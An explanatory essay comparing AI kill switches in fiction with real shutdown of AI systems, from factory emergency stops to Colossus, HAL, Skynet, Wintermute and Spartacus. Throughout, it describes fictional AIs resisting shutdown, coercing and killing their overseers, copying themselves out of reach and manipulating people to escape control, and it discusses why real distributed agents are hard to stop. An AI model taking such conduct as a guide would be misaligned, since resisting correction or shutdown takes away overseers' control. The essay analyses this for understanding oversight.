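# AI shutdown and kill switches in fiction, and how they compare with real control of AI

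## What is an AI kill switch, in a story and in reality?

An AI kill switch is an emergency means of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The term is loose and can refer to cutting the power to a building or to closing the account through which someone reaches a program over the internet. Novelists and film-makers have told stories about such switches since the 1950s. In many of these stories, a government, an army or a company pays for a thinking machine, the machine goes beyond what its owners wanted, and they try to restrict or destroy it, often against the wishes of the scientists who built it.

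Legislators have also proposed AI kill switches. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a state bill that would have required AI companies to provide them, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports. In July 2026, after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a large code repository, two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposed the bill and traced the whole effort to science fiction, citing the example of a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people in charge of it. Whether that criticism is fair depends on how closely the machines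 in the stories resemble the systems that companies now run. This is harder to judge because the term "kill switch" comes from a much simpler kind of machine.

### The stop button on the factory floor

Dictionary.com dates the term *kill switch* to 1950–60 and gives its first meaning as a mechanism that shuts a machine down immediately. Engineers usually call this an emergency stop. Unlike an ordinary off switch, which shuts the machine down in an orderly sequence to prevent damage, an emergency stop halts it as fast as possible, even if this damages the equipment. It has to be simple enough for a panicking operator or a passer-by to use.

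The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006) sets out in detail what an emergency stop must do, and the regulation that will replace it in January 2027 repeats the rule almost word for word. The stop control must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. Once someone has pressed it, the stop command holds until someone deliberately releases it, which permits a restart but does not start the machine. Where several machines work together, the stop must also halt any linked equipment that would be dangerous if left running. The law exempts hand-held machines and any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

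Manufacturers must also treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them, which is important for the comparison with AI. The rule exists because an emergency stop helps only if somebody recognises the danger and acts in time, whereas a fixed guard over a blade protects even a worker who has not noticed the danger.

The new regulation also requires, as the 2006 directive did not, that people be able at all times to correct machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", which roughly means machinery that goes on learning. AI researchers call the corresponding property in software corrigibility. A corrigible system lets its operators correct it or switch it off without resisting. Resistance isn't a concern with a circular saw, which can't react when someone reaches for the button, but most of the drama in the stories comes from machines that can.

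### Stopping, withdrawing and destroying

The term picked up more meanings when it moved from factories to electronics. Dictionary.com's second definition is a remote command to "lock, disable, or wipe" a device, such as a stolen phone. An owner who recovers the phone can undo a lock, but wiping erases what was on it.

Stories about thinking machines don't distinguish between stopping, withdrawing and destroying a system, and neither do many people who talk about AI. Stopping a system ends a running process, which someone can start again. Withdrawing it from use means that nobody can run or reach it, although it still exists. Destroying it is the most drastic, because it means erasing the system and every copy. Strictly speaking, "shutdown" means only stopping the system, whether or not it or any copy survives.

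The distinction hardly matters for a machine that fills a single room. Early computers were large electrical devices, typically with an emergency off switch on or near the operator's console. It is easy to imagine a fictional supercomputer built the same way, with programs and memory that exist nowhere else. In an afternoon, one determined person could stop it with the switch, put it out of use by locking the door and posting a guard, and destroy it with an axe, and could see at each step whether it had worked. A real kill switch can also be simple at that scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that for a single building or data centre it could be "trivially easy", a matter of pulling a plug or blocking internet access.

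A chatbot that millions of people use runs on a model, which is essentially a file of numbers called weights. The company sets these numbers by training the model, and they determine how the chatbot responds to what a user types. Anyone who has the file can copy it. The company runs copies on many computers to serve its customers, and The Indian Express notes that these computers are in data centres across the world, with backup systems designed to keep them running through a power cut.

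Suppose the company wants to shut this chatbot down. It can stop a process on one server, which ends some conversations while the other copies keep answering. It can refuse every request from the public, so that to customers the chatbot seems to no longer exist. But the weights are still in storage, and the company could restore the service at any time. To destroy the model, it would have to delete the weights from every server and backup, then find any copies that had been given away or stolen. There is no single place it could check to confirm that every copy was gone.

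Some fictional machines are spread across a network rather than kept in one room. In Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein" (1964), a mind arises in the world's telephone network after satellites link it together. When people try to shut the satellites down, they find that the satellites no longer respond to commands from the ground.

None of the three acts reverses what the system has already done. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an AI system that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the AI may not cancel the payment, and somebody still has to find out whether the money has gone.

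### What there is to switch off

The payment example involves an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions over many steps, such as sending emails or changing customer records. To do this, the model needs a harness, the ordinary software that gives it memory, tools and repeated prompts. Typically, the harness sends the model a description of the task, and the model replies with text that names a next step. The harness carries out the step, adds the result to its record, and sends the longer record back to the model for another reply. The loop continues until the task is finished or something interrupts it.

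Thinh Nguyen, a University of Florida law professor quoted in the Arizona Daily Star, compares the arrangement to a play. The model is the actor, and the harness is everything else, including the stage and script. He argues that the actor can be replaced. If one company cuts off access to its model, the harness can send the same record to another company's model and carry on. Nguyen adds that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and may sit anywhere on the internet, so he concludes that only shutting down the whole internet could guarantee a stop.

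That conclusion holds for a harness that nobody can locate, but not for every agent. In NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, defines a kill switch as the ability to interrupt the execution of an agent's action. He says whoever deployed the agent can do this by denying it the computing power it runs on. This becomes harder once the program has spread beyond the machines it started on. Papernot gives the example of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next, so people would have to interrupt all the copies at once. He and Nguyen therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest. An agent is similar to the computer in the single room only while it stays on its operator's own servers.

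A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies that build them include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Newer models overtake older ones, so a law on frontier models covers different systems from one year to the next. Oversight means the people, rules and technical measures through which humans monitor and correct an AI system. A kill switch is one part of oversight, and if the factory rule applies to AI too, it should be the backup for when the other parts have failed.

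### The plot with a sponsor

In these stories, the sponsor is the government, military or company that pays for a machine and claims authority over it. In the basic plot, a sponsor commissions a machine for some purpose, usually a serious one such as defence, and the machine goes beyond that purpose. The sponsor and the scientists disagree about what to do, and by the time anyone acts, the machine may have plans of its own.

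In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American defence computer Colossus and its Soviet counterpart, Guardian, seize control of the world and end war by harsh measures against human beings. This fulfils the instruction to end war, though in a way that neither government had in mind. A machine can exceed its purpose without disobeying anybody, by pursuing that purpose further than its sponsor would.

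The disagreement between sponsor and scientists does not arise on a factory floor, where anyone who sees a hand near the blade may press the emergency stop without asking permission. A sponsor's machine is expensive and perhaps vital to national defence, and the people with the authority to stop it seldom understand it and may be reluctant to stop it. The plot therefore raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the switch works and who decides to use it.

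Earlier tales of dangerous machines mostly did without this dispute. In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), three chapters set out an argument that machines are developing so fast that it would be safer to forbid them further progress, and the people of Erewhon ban machinery altogether. The whole society acts on a forecast, before any machine has done anything. The NPR critic Bob Mondello observes in Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* that Butler barely touched on the idea of machines becoming conscious. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which machines do rebel, introduced the word "robot". A company's artificial workers rise up and kill most of humanity, and the secret of how to make more of them is lost in the process. The company is a sponsor of sorts, but it sells labour in bulk, and the conflict is a revolt of servants against masters. The later plot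 added a particular machine with an owner and an assigned task, and a decision about whether to stop it.

A kill switch story needs a machine that can care about being shut down. According to Mondello, the robots that caused havoc in films before 1968 were generally following someone else's orders, so HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, came as a shock. HAL turns on the astronauts after two of them decide to shut down some of its functions. Mondello presents the world-conquering computer of *Colossus* as the next step, a couple of years later. That is the right order for the films, but the novel *Colossus* appeared in 1966, two years before Kubrick's film.

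This comparison includes a story about AI if an attempt to restrict or destroy the machine drives the plot. *Colossus* clearly qualifies. Spike Jonze's film *Her*, about a man whose digital assistant becomes his girlfriend, does not, and neither do the *Star Wars* films with their likeable droids. *R.U.R.* is also excluded because its plot is about the robots' uprising, not anyone's effort to switch them off. Since this test deliberately selects stories of conflict, the works that pass it don't show how often fiction in general portrays AI as a menace. Novels and their film versions count as separate works because an adaptation can change who tries to stop the machine and whether the attempt succeeds.

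## What happens in stories where a government puts a machine in charge of its weapons?

In *Colossus*, *WarGames* and the *Terminator* films, the United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles because it expects the computer to be faster or more reliable than people. People later need to stop the computer but can't, for a different reason in each story. The builders of Colossus sealed it off to keep enemies out, so they can't get in either. In *WarGames* people could unplug the computer, but the missile silos would treat its loss as a Soviet attack and launch. In *Terminator 2* the operators try to pull the plug, and the computer starts a nuclear war to stop them.

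### Colossus

Early in D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the President tells the world that a machine has been responsible for the nation's defence since eight o'clock that morning. The scientist Charles Forbin designed it to react automatically to a nuclear attack. A 1967 Kirkus review quoted the book's claim that "no human being can touch Colossus" once it has started. The claim is a boast, because an enemy planning a surprise attack would want to disable the machine first and would have no way to reach it.

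In the opening scene of Joseph Sargent's film version (1970), Forbin walks alone through the machine's vast halls, activates it with a hand-held device and closes a bomb-proof hatch behind him, as Frame Rated's *Colossus* describes it. A critical essay on the film, also titled *Colossus*, adds that the last switch he flips is labelled "Danger Radiation". The computer sits under the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor, so nobody can disable it by cutting the mains supply, and a radioactive moat stops anyone from reaching it with an axe. The film's characters call it "self-sufficient, self-protected, self-generated", in lines quoted by Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020). Keeping a computer in one place ought to make it easier to switch off, but it also allows its builders to fortify it more easily.

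Colossus soon reports that "there is another system", a Soviet machine called Guardian that American intelligence had failed to identify, and asks for a communication link to it. By this time Forbin's team has had several warnings, which Fehlinger (2001) describes in *Colossus and the Singularity*, a mailing-list post that transcribes much of the film's dialogue. A diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds of processor time finishes in 6.45. Forbin tells the President that the machine's computing power has grown about 200-fold and that the part that simulates human learning is not working as expected, then says his team has no complaints. Fehlinger calls this "outrageous soft-pedalling" and suspects that Forbin is either close to lying or deep in denial. In the exchange he transcribes, nobody asks whether to halt the machine while they investigate.

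The President approves the link because Forbin has told him that they will learn a lot about the Soviet system, a reason unrelated to the machine's safety. According to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, both governments first take precautions to protect their secrets. The two computers begin with the multiplication table, reach calculus in less than an hour, and then move on to mathematics that no one in the room can follow. The President and the Soviet leader fear that the machines are trading secrets after all, and they agree to cut the line against the strong advice of Forbin and his Soviet counterpart, Dr Kuprin.

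Cutting the line stops the machines from communicating with each other, and both demand that the humans restore the link. When the two governments refuse, Colossus fires a nuclear missile at a Soviet oil installation and Guardian fires one at an American air base in Texas. The leaders then give in, and Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but it is slightly too late to stop the other missile, which destroys the oil installation and the town around it.

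The governments therefore did have a switch, but it controlled the cable rather than the computers, and they stopped using it because doing so had led to the destruction of a town. The fortress prevents anyone from cutting the power to Colossus, but it is only because of the missiles that nobody dares to touch the controls still in human hands. The AI researcher David Pynadath makes a similar point as a joke in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), observing that Colossus could have done just as well without any superior intelligence by following a single rule: if someone refuses a demand, bomb them.

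After the link, the two machines merge. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* notes that the combined machine calls itself Unity and later, when it addresses the public, World Control. (The essay *Colossus* says instead that the American machine destroys the Soviet one, which does not match the other accounts of the film.) The merger makes a national kill switch nearly worthless. Even if the President could stop the computer under the Rockies, the Soviet half would still have missiles, and Pynadath points out that Guardian has a decentralised design, so there may be no single place to shut it down. Fehlinger argues that the United States never had a veto, because either machine might have taken control without the other and the Americans did not know that Guardian was being built.

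Forbin and Kuprin meet in Rome to plan how to shut the machines down. The machines find out, threaten Moscow to force the Soviet government to have Kuprin killed, and put Forbin under constant surveillance. Forbin persuades Colossus that he needs private nights with a mistress. His colleague Cleo Markham poses as the mistress and carries messages to the rest of the team.

The conspirators try two kinds of sabotage. During routine maintenance, two of the programmers, Fisher and Johnson, load a program that they hope will overload the computer. It fails, and Colossus has them shot. The other plan is for technicians to secretly replace the triggers on the warheads with fakes, which the two governments expect to take three years. This is the better plan, because nobody would have to obey a Colossus without working warheads. When Colossus orders the missiles aimed at countries it does not yet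 control, the technicians gain a reason to open the missiles much sooner, and the conspirators celebrate. But Colossus has been watching the technicians. During a worldwide broadcast, it detonates two of the missiles in their silos, killing thousands of people.

The novel follows roughly the same course but gives Forbin a different part. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) describes him as having misgivings before the machine is turned on, while the President is eager to go ahead. When the two computers begin to link up, Forbin and his team try to stop or slow them, whereas in the film he argues for the link. The film's Forbin also tells the press at the launch that Colossus cannot "initiate new thought", and he shows clear alarm only when the leaders decide to cut the line. The President is confident in both versions. In the film he praises Colossus as the perfect defence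 system, and the essay *Colossus* describes him as "bizarrely complacent" about handing over the country's missiles.

Forbin makes a remark about *Frankenstein* in both the novel and the film, but he blames different people. In Dellinger's synopsis of the novel, a worried colleague suggests that the book should be banned reading for scientists, and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for non-scientists. He is mocking people like the President, who want the machine without understanding it. In the film, Forbin is slightly drunk and looking at the bodies of Fisher and Johnson when he says, meaning himself, that the book ought to be required reading for all scientists.

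In the novel, Colossus destroys Los Angeles as punishment, while in the film it sets off the two explosions in the silos. In both versions Colossus predicts that Forbin will come to love it, and Forbin answers "Never!" but still has no way to stop the machine.

### WarGames

John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983) begins with a launch drill that officers in underground missile centres believe is real. Many refuse to turn the keys that would fire the missiles. John McKittrick, a systems engineer at NORAD (the command that watches North American airspace for attack), sees this as a fault in the system and proposes to take the men "out of the loop". The government removes the officers and gives launch control to a computer called WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), which simulates wars day and night and learns from them.

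Until then, two officers at each launch centre had to turn their keys together, so that no one person could start a war. This also meant that either officer could prevent a launch by doing nothing. In effect, every launch centre had an off switch, and the drill had just shown that officers would use it. McKittrick's reform removes the switch because he thinks those officers should have launched.

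David Lightman, a teenage hacker in Seattle, reaches WOPR by telephone while looking for a company that makes computer games. He guesses the password and chooses "Global Thermonuclear War", playing the Soviet side. Radar screens at NORAD then show Soviet missiles that do not exist. Lightman breaks the connection, but WOPR continues the game. The writers had asked Willis Ware, a computer-security expert at RAND, whether an outsider could plausibly get in this way. He told them that even a secure military computer might have remote access so that people could work from home at weekends. WOPR's construction is almost the reverse of Colossus's, since a schoolboy can get into it from his bedroom, but its owners still can't stop it.

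WOPR is trying to win, without malice, and can't tell a simulated war from a real one. When it simulates a massive Soviet attack, NORAD prepares to strike back. Stephen Falken, the scientist who created the program and has since gone into hiding, persuades the commanders to wait until American bases confirm they have been hit. The bases report that nothing has happened, and the commanders call off the retaliation. So far, human judgement has worked, as it did in the drill.

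But WOPR continues the game and starts working out the launch codes by trial and error. The staff try to log in and cancel the launch but fail. The commanding general demands that they unplug the computer. McKittrick explains that the silo computers would treat a shutdown as the destruction of NORAD and carry out their last instructions, which are to fire.

Engineers call this arrangement fail-deadly, the opposite of fail-safe. A fail-safe device settles into a harmless state when it breaks, as a lift does when its brakes clamp on after a cable snaps. The silos do the most dangerous thing they can when they lose contact with headquarters. If they waited for permission to launch, an enemy could prevent any retaliation by destroying headquarters first, so the designers made them treat silence as proof of an attack. But the silos can't distinguish silence caused by a Soviet warhead from silence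 caused by an American general.

Pulling the plug in *WarGames* would stop WOPR at once and completely, but the missiles would still launch, because other equipment depends on WOPR and responds to its absence. A better switch would not prevent this. The characters would need a way to tell the silos that the shutdown was deliberate, and no one had provided one.

Since unplugging WOPR is ruled out, Falken and Lightman set it to play noughts and crosses against itself. The game always ends in a draw between competent players. After a long run of draws, WOPR applies the lesson to its war plans, tests every one, finds no winner and gives up control of the missiles. Falken and Lightman avert the war without a shutdown, by changing what the machine is trying to do. This works only because WOPR can learn and, unlike Colossus, isn't trying to rule anyone. The film later influenced US policy on computer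 security.

### The Terminator films

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier sent back from 2029, tells Sarah Connor that defence computers, trusted to run everything, became intelligent and came to see all people as a threat, including those on their own side. They decided in a microsecond to exterminate humanity. Reese mentions no attempt to stop them, and the film doesn't include the event people often remember, in which a computer attacks when its operators try to switch it off.

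In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), a humanlike robot called a Terminator, captured and reprogrammed by the human side, briefly describes an attempt to shut down a military AI called Skynet. A company called Cyberdyne becomes the main supplier of computers to the American military. The military's unmanned bombers perform perfectly, and the government pays for Skynet, which takes human decisions out of strategic defence. Skynet goes into service on 4 August 1997, learns at a rapidly growing rate and becomes self-aware on 29 August. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and Skynet launches its missiles at Russia.

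John Connor, Sarah's young son, asks why Skynet would attack Russia, since Russia and America are now friends. The Terminator answers that Skynet knows the Russian counter-attack will eliminate its enemies in America. Skynet uses Russia's missiles against its operators instead of firing on them itself, and three billion people die.

The film never shows what the plug was or whether pulling it would have worked. The operators lose because Skynet understands what they are about to do and can act before they finish. They also give it a reason to act, since in this account it attacks only after they try to shut it down. The story describes a hazard that neither *Colossus* nor *WarGames* has in quite this form, which is that trying to use an off switch could trigger an attack. Whether a real system would resist in that way is a separate question.

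In *Terminator 2*, the characters try to stop anyone from ever building Skynet. Sarah sets out to kill Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne engineer whose work will lead to it, but can't bring herself to do it. Once Dyson learns what his research will cause, he helps to destroy it. His work is based on a damaged chip from the robot in the first film, so the group has to get rid of that chip as well as his files and laboratory. Dyson dies in the raid. The friendly Terminator then asks to be lowered into molten steel because it has the same kind of chip in its own head. This is the only one of these attempts to stop a machine that tries to destroy every copy and every means of making another. It seems to succeed within the film, but later sequels undo it.

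The table sets the stories side by side. It leaves out the 1984 *Terminator*, in which nobody tries to switch the computers off.

| Work | Why no switch works | Who tries to stop the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* (novel, 1966) | The design keeps everyone out | Forbin, Markham and other saboteurs | Colossus has saboteurs executed and destroys Los Angeles |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (film, 1970) | A sealed site with its own power, and missiles that punish interference | Both governments, then Forbin's team | Colossus rules the world |
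| *WarGames* (1983) | The silos would treat a shutdown as an attack | NORAD staff, Falken and Lightman | WOPR learns that nobody can win and stops |
| *Terminator 2* (1991) | Skynet attacks before its operators can finish | Its operators; then Sarah, John, Dyson and the Terminator | Nuclear war in the original future, which the group apparently prevents |

### Would anyone build a machine without a switch?

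An engineer might object that no competent designer would make the mistake these stories depend on. The essay *Colossus* makes this objection to the 1970 film, whose plot requires both superpowers to have given computers irrevocable control of their missiles. The essay finds the film's warning too implausible to have much force. Large computer programs always contain errors, and a designer who can't stop a machine will have trouble correcting them. Even factory machines, which are far less dangerous, generally need an emergency stop. Pynadath also asks why the Air Force would agree to fund a project that would put the entire military out of work.

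Pynadath also offers a partial answer. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, comes from a space exploration programme and has a mechanism that lets an astronaut deactivate its higher functions. Colossus comes from a military programme whose designers wanted to keep people out, presumably Soviets. Pynadath jokes that anyone hoping to build an evil computer should seek sponsors who are "more paranoid about other people than about the technology itself".

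Nuclear deterrence provides a serious argument for leaving out the off switch. A government deters a nuclear attack by convincing its enemy that it will retaliate, so the enemy has a strong interest in finding a switch that could prevent the retaliation. The enemy might bomb the room that contains it, bribe or blackmail the person in charge of it, or forge the order to use it. The simplicity that makes an emergency stop useful in a factory would be a disastrous weakness in a nuclear deterrent. Removing the switch leaves the enemy without that target. The government must also tell the enemy that it has removed the switch, because a threat can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. In this respect, the President's proud announcement in *Colossus* makes sense.

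Real weapons designers have partly followed this reasoning. American ballistic missiles on test flights carry a device that lets safety officers destroy them in the air. Missiles on alert have no such device, and a common explanation is that an enemy who learned the command could use it too. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation even after a strike had killed the country's leaders. But by most accounts even Perimeter left the last step to officers in a protected bunker. The engineer's objection is therefore too strong as a claim about weapons in general, although it is more convincing for a computer that makes the whole decision alone.

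The deterrence argument is also weaker than it seems, because a switch weakens deterrence only if the enemy can count on using it. Suppose the harm to an attacker from retaliation would be ten times its gain from an unanswered strike. On a simple comparison of expected gains and losses, a strike would be worth the risk only if the attacker had a better than ten-in-eleven chance, about 91 per cent, of disabling the machine. A well-guarded switch that several people had to operate together would hardly offer those odds. A government that believes it is about to be attacked may accept much worse odds, because it no longer expects peace if it holds back. So there is a good case for guarding the switch heavily, but a case for removing it only if the owner is far more worried about the enemy disabling the machine than about the machine making a mistake.

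Deterrence also doesn't require most of what makes Colossus dangerous. A device that fired back after a nuclear explosion, and did nothing else, would deter an enemy just as well. It might go off by accident, but it could not demand a telephone line to Moscow or punish people for cutting it. Forbin's sponsors wanted retaliation that nobody could stop, and they got it by putting a machine that learns, communicates and chooses its own targets behind a bomb-proof door. The argument that an off switch would invite a first strike also doesn't apply to a machine with no enemy to deter, such as a company's chatbot.

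## What happens in stories when someone pulls the plug?

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), an astronaut switches off HAL 9000, the ship's computer, by entering the compartment that holds its memory and removing the modules by hand. In other stories, people try to stop a machine with an argument, a police force or a computer virus. The methods differ in who can reach the switch and how much people lose by using it. James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is unusual because its characters test the switch before they need it.

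### Taking HAL apart

In Stanley Kubrick's film, HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts David Bowman and Frank Poole bring the part inside and find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a small work pod so that HAL can't hear them, and agree that they may have to disconnect it. They would need to cut off its higher functions without disturbing the automatic systems that keep the ship running. HAL reads their lips through the pod's window.

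HAL kills Poole while he is working outside the ship. When Bowman goes out to recover him, HAL locks Bowman out and turns off the life support of three hibernating crew members. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock he can open by hand. HAL still controls the doors and the air, but Bowman is wearing a space suit and helmet when he reaches the memory compartment, so HAL can only talk. It reassures him, then pleads and says it is afraid. As Bowman removes its modules one by one, HAL's mind fails, and it sings "Daisy Bell" before it stops.

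In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, shutting HAL down works, but the astronauts are in danger until they can do it. They can't do it quickly or without talking it over first, which gives HAL time to act. Four of the five people on board die before Bowman pulls the first module.

In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, written alongside the film, the order to disconnect HAL comes from Earth, and HAL cuts off the message by faking an antenna failure. When Bowman later starts to wake the hibernating crew, HAL opens the airlocks and lets the air out of the ship. Bowman survives by finding an emergency shelter with its own oxygen and a spare suit. Mission Control has the authority to switch HAL off, but only a person on the ship can do it. Bowman doesn't destroy HAL in either version, and HAL's creator restarts it in the sequel, *2010*.

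### Talking a machine into stopping

A few weeks before Kubrick's film opened, the television series *Star Trek* broadcast "The Ultimate Computer". Starfleet, the service that runs the starship *Enterprise*, installs a computer called M-5 to see whether it can do the work of most of the crew. M-5 destroys an unmanned freighter, and Captain Kirk orders his engineers to disconnect it, but it has surrounded itself with a force field. A crewman who tries to unplug it dies when it draws a beam of power directly from the ship's engines. Its inventor, Richard Daystrom, explains that M-5 needed a new source of power and the man got in the way.

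The engineers then try to cut M-5's control of the ship at another point. They lose time on this before discovering that M-5 has already moved its controls elsewhere and left a signal running as a decoy. Meanwhile M-5 treats a training exercise as a real battle and kills everyone aboard another starship.

Kirk finally stops M-5 by talking to it. Daystrom built it by copying patterns from his own mind, and it shares his belief that murder is wrong and that a murderer deserves to die. Kirk leads it to admit that it has committed murder, and it switches itself off. The shutdown leaves the *Enterprise* with its shields down in front of ships that have permission to destroy it, and Kirk has to gamble that their commander will hold his fire.

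The argument works only because M-5 happens to have a conscience, which Kirk learns about by chance late in the crisis, so nobody could have planned on it as a safeguard. The argument would have failed with a computer that placed no value on human life, and one with a slightly different moral code might have decided that it had acted in self-defence.

In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), a story about a page long, engineers connect all the computers on ninety-six billion planets into one machine and ask it whether there is a God. It replies that there is one now. The man who made the last connection understands the danger at once and leaps for the nearby switch, but a bolt of lightning from a cloudless sky kills him and fuses the switch shut. The engineers could learn what the machine was only by turning it on, and by then it was too powerful to turn off.

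### A law against clever machines

In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), governments require AIs to have a kill switch from the start. The law also limits how intelligent an AI may become, and the Turing police enforce that limit. One character says that every AI has an electromagnetic shotgun "wired to its forehead", and that the police will wipe any machine that starts working out how to make itself smarter.

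An AI called Wintermute, owned by a wealthy family, wants to merge with another AI and escape its restrictions. It can't remove them alone, so it recruits a group of criminals, including a hacker called Case. Three Turing agents work out the plot and arrest Case, but Wintermute kills all three with nearby gardening machines. Case and his partners then remove the last lock, which needs a spoken password that Wintermute's makers have prevented it from knowing.

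Gibson's switch is probably the best designed in these stories. The police can use it without fighting their way into a room full of equipment, and the builders have even kept the machine from learning the word that would free it. Yet no one fires the shotgun, which depends on the police noticing what an AI is planning and deciding to act. Wintermute evades them by paying and manipulating people, whom the law doesn't limit in the same way.

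### Copies that outrun the switch

Wintermute has an owner and an address, but the program in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) has neither. Gregory Burgess, a Canadian student, writes it to break into a computer, install a copy of itself and search the telephone lines for the next machine to enter. When it begins to spread in earnest, he sends out a second program to kill it. The first program stops responding to him, and he concludes that it is dead.

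Three years later the program contacts Burgess. It now calls itself P-1, speaks fluent English and occupies some 20,000 computers. Burgess had written the original to avoid detection, so he should have expected a surviving copy to stay silent. His kill switch may well have erased many copies, but he had no way to count the ones it missed.

P-1 later wants a new kind of computer memory large enough to hold all of it in one place, where it could think faster. Moving there would remove its best protection, because the authorities would then have a single building to attack. But Ryan ends the book by hinting that something of P-1 survives elsewhere even after they move against it.

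### Switches that take the networks down

Removing a program that has spread through the world's computers might require wrecking those computers. Wally Pfister's film *Transcendence* (2014) opens after this has happened, in a city without electricity or the internet, where a shopkeeper props a door open with a keyboard. The film then goes back to when a dying researcher, Will Caster, has his wife Evelyn upload his mind to a computer. The uploaded Will connects to the internet, builds a laboratory in the desert and develops microscopic machines that heal people but also let him control the people they heal. Government agents and anti-technology militants together prepare a virus to destroy him.

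The virus will also destroy everything that depends on the networks Will has entered. Evelyn agrees to carry it in her body, and Will knowingly takes it in at her request when the militants threaten to kill a friend. So the switch requires the machine's cooperation, and using it cuts off power and communications for everyone on Earth. It may not have worked completely, because the closing scene suggests that some of the microscopic machines are still active in the Casters' garden.

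The last two *Mission: Impossible* films, *Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), offer a way out of this bargain. The Entity is an AI that has spread through the world's networks, and in the second film it takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. Its original source code is in a sunken Russian submarine, behind a lock with a two-part key. Governments want to capture and control the Entity, but the agent Ethan Hunt wants to destroy it. Characters warn him that destroying it outright could bring down the networks too.

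Hunt's team combines the source code with a piece of hostile software to force the Entity into a single storage drive in a bunker. A pickpocket named Grace then has a fraction of a second to pull the drive out. The plan is absurdly convenient, but the screenwriters needed it because no hero can fight a machine that exists everywhere. By the climax, they had turned the Entity into an object that someone could hold in one hand.

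### An experiment on a space station

In Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, a worldwide computer network called TITAN manages most of civilisation, and engineers have begun to give it programs that teach themselves. At the start of the book, surveyors on the Moon ask the network what resources are available for levelling some ground. As Daily Kos' *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas* (2024) recounts, the network works out its own solution and carries it out, bombarding the site with rocks from a cargo launcher. The surveyors are still nearby and barely survive.

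Raymond Dyer, a computer scientist who advises the government, has to decide what to do about TITAN. More upgrades may lead to worse accidents, but without them TITAN will struggle to run an increasingly complicated world. Dyer remembers a space station where biologists studied organisms too dangerous to risk releasing on Earth, and he proposes studying an AI the same way. The government takes over a nearly finished orbital city, names it Janus after the two-faced Roman god, and puts the armed forces in charge. A computer system called Spartacus will run the station, and thousands of people will live there and try to switch Spartacus off.

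Dyer's team gives Spartacus an instinct to survive, but the novel also gives a reason to expect something similar to arise by itself. A system with an overriding purpose would soon work out that "its own continued existence was an essential prerequisite" for achieving it, according to a passage a reader quotes on the Goodreads page for *The Two Faces Of Tomorrow*. Hogan drew on the ideas of AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also advised Kubrick on *2001*.

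In a chapter that Baen Books publishes online, the scientist Melvin Krantz explains the plan to a room of officers. Eight processing centres, called Super-Primaries, control the rest of Spartacus. Shutting them down would put the system to sleep, like a person whose heart and lungs keep working while the higher parts of the brain are inactive. Bowman and Poole discuss the same kind of partial shutdown in the pod. Krantz wants to avoid cutting all the power because that would make the station uninhabitable, which would be a dismal lesson for Earth.

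The plan begins with cutting power to one of the eight centres. An officer points out that any well-designed network would shift the work to the others. But Spartacus should realise that whatever turned off one centre could turn off the rest, and try to restore the centre by rerouting electricity. Dyer expects people to lose this round, since Spartacus can monitor every connection and try combinations billions of times faster than they can.

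Next the team will cut the power at a substation that only a person can operate. Spartacus can't reroute around that cut, but it also commands repair drones, which could build a bypass. To do that, it would have to work out that the problem came from a particular physical location. People would then tear out the bypass, and the drones might build another. Krantz would be satisfied if the conflict went no further, because a few thousand people could "pull a system to pieces faster than drones can put it together".

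He is more worried that Spartacus might go on to reason that, if its drones need access to the substation to repair it, whoever keeps breaking it must need access too. Spartacus could then try to keep people out, and the garrison would force its way in with weapons and specially built destroyer drones. If this failed, people would use manual switches to turn off the solar power plant that supplies Spartacus and its machinery. A separate fusion plant, outside Spartacus's control, would keep the air and emergency services going.

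Krantz also decides beforehand what would count as failure. General Mark Linsay, who commands the operation, says that every measure up to this point could exist on Earth. If Spartacus survives them all, people have lost, and TITAN must not be given the same abilities. From then on the garrison may use any means. Ships waiting nearby will fire missiles at the solar receivers, automatically if they lose contact with the station for any reason. The silos in *WarGames* follow almost the same rule, except that losing contact there starts a war instead of turning off a machine. Dyer thinks wasting time and money on an unnecessary attack is better than wasting lives. If even the missiles fail, everyone is to evacuate through sealed shafts with lifts that Spartacus can't operate.

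This is far more careful than anything in *Colossus* or on HAL's ship. Krantz ends by assuring the officers that they will always win the last round. He is irritated when a colonel asks whether Spartacus might attack people, and he thinks it very unlikely that Spartacus will ever form the idea of a human adversary.

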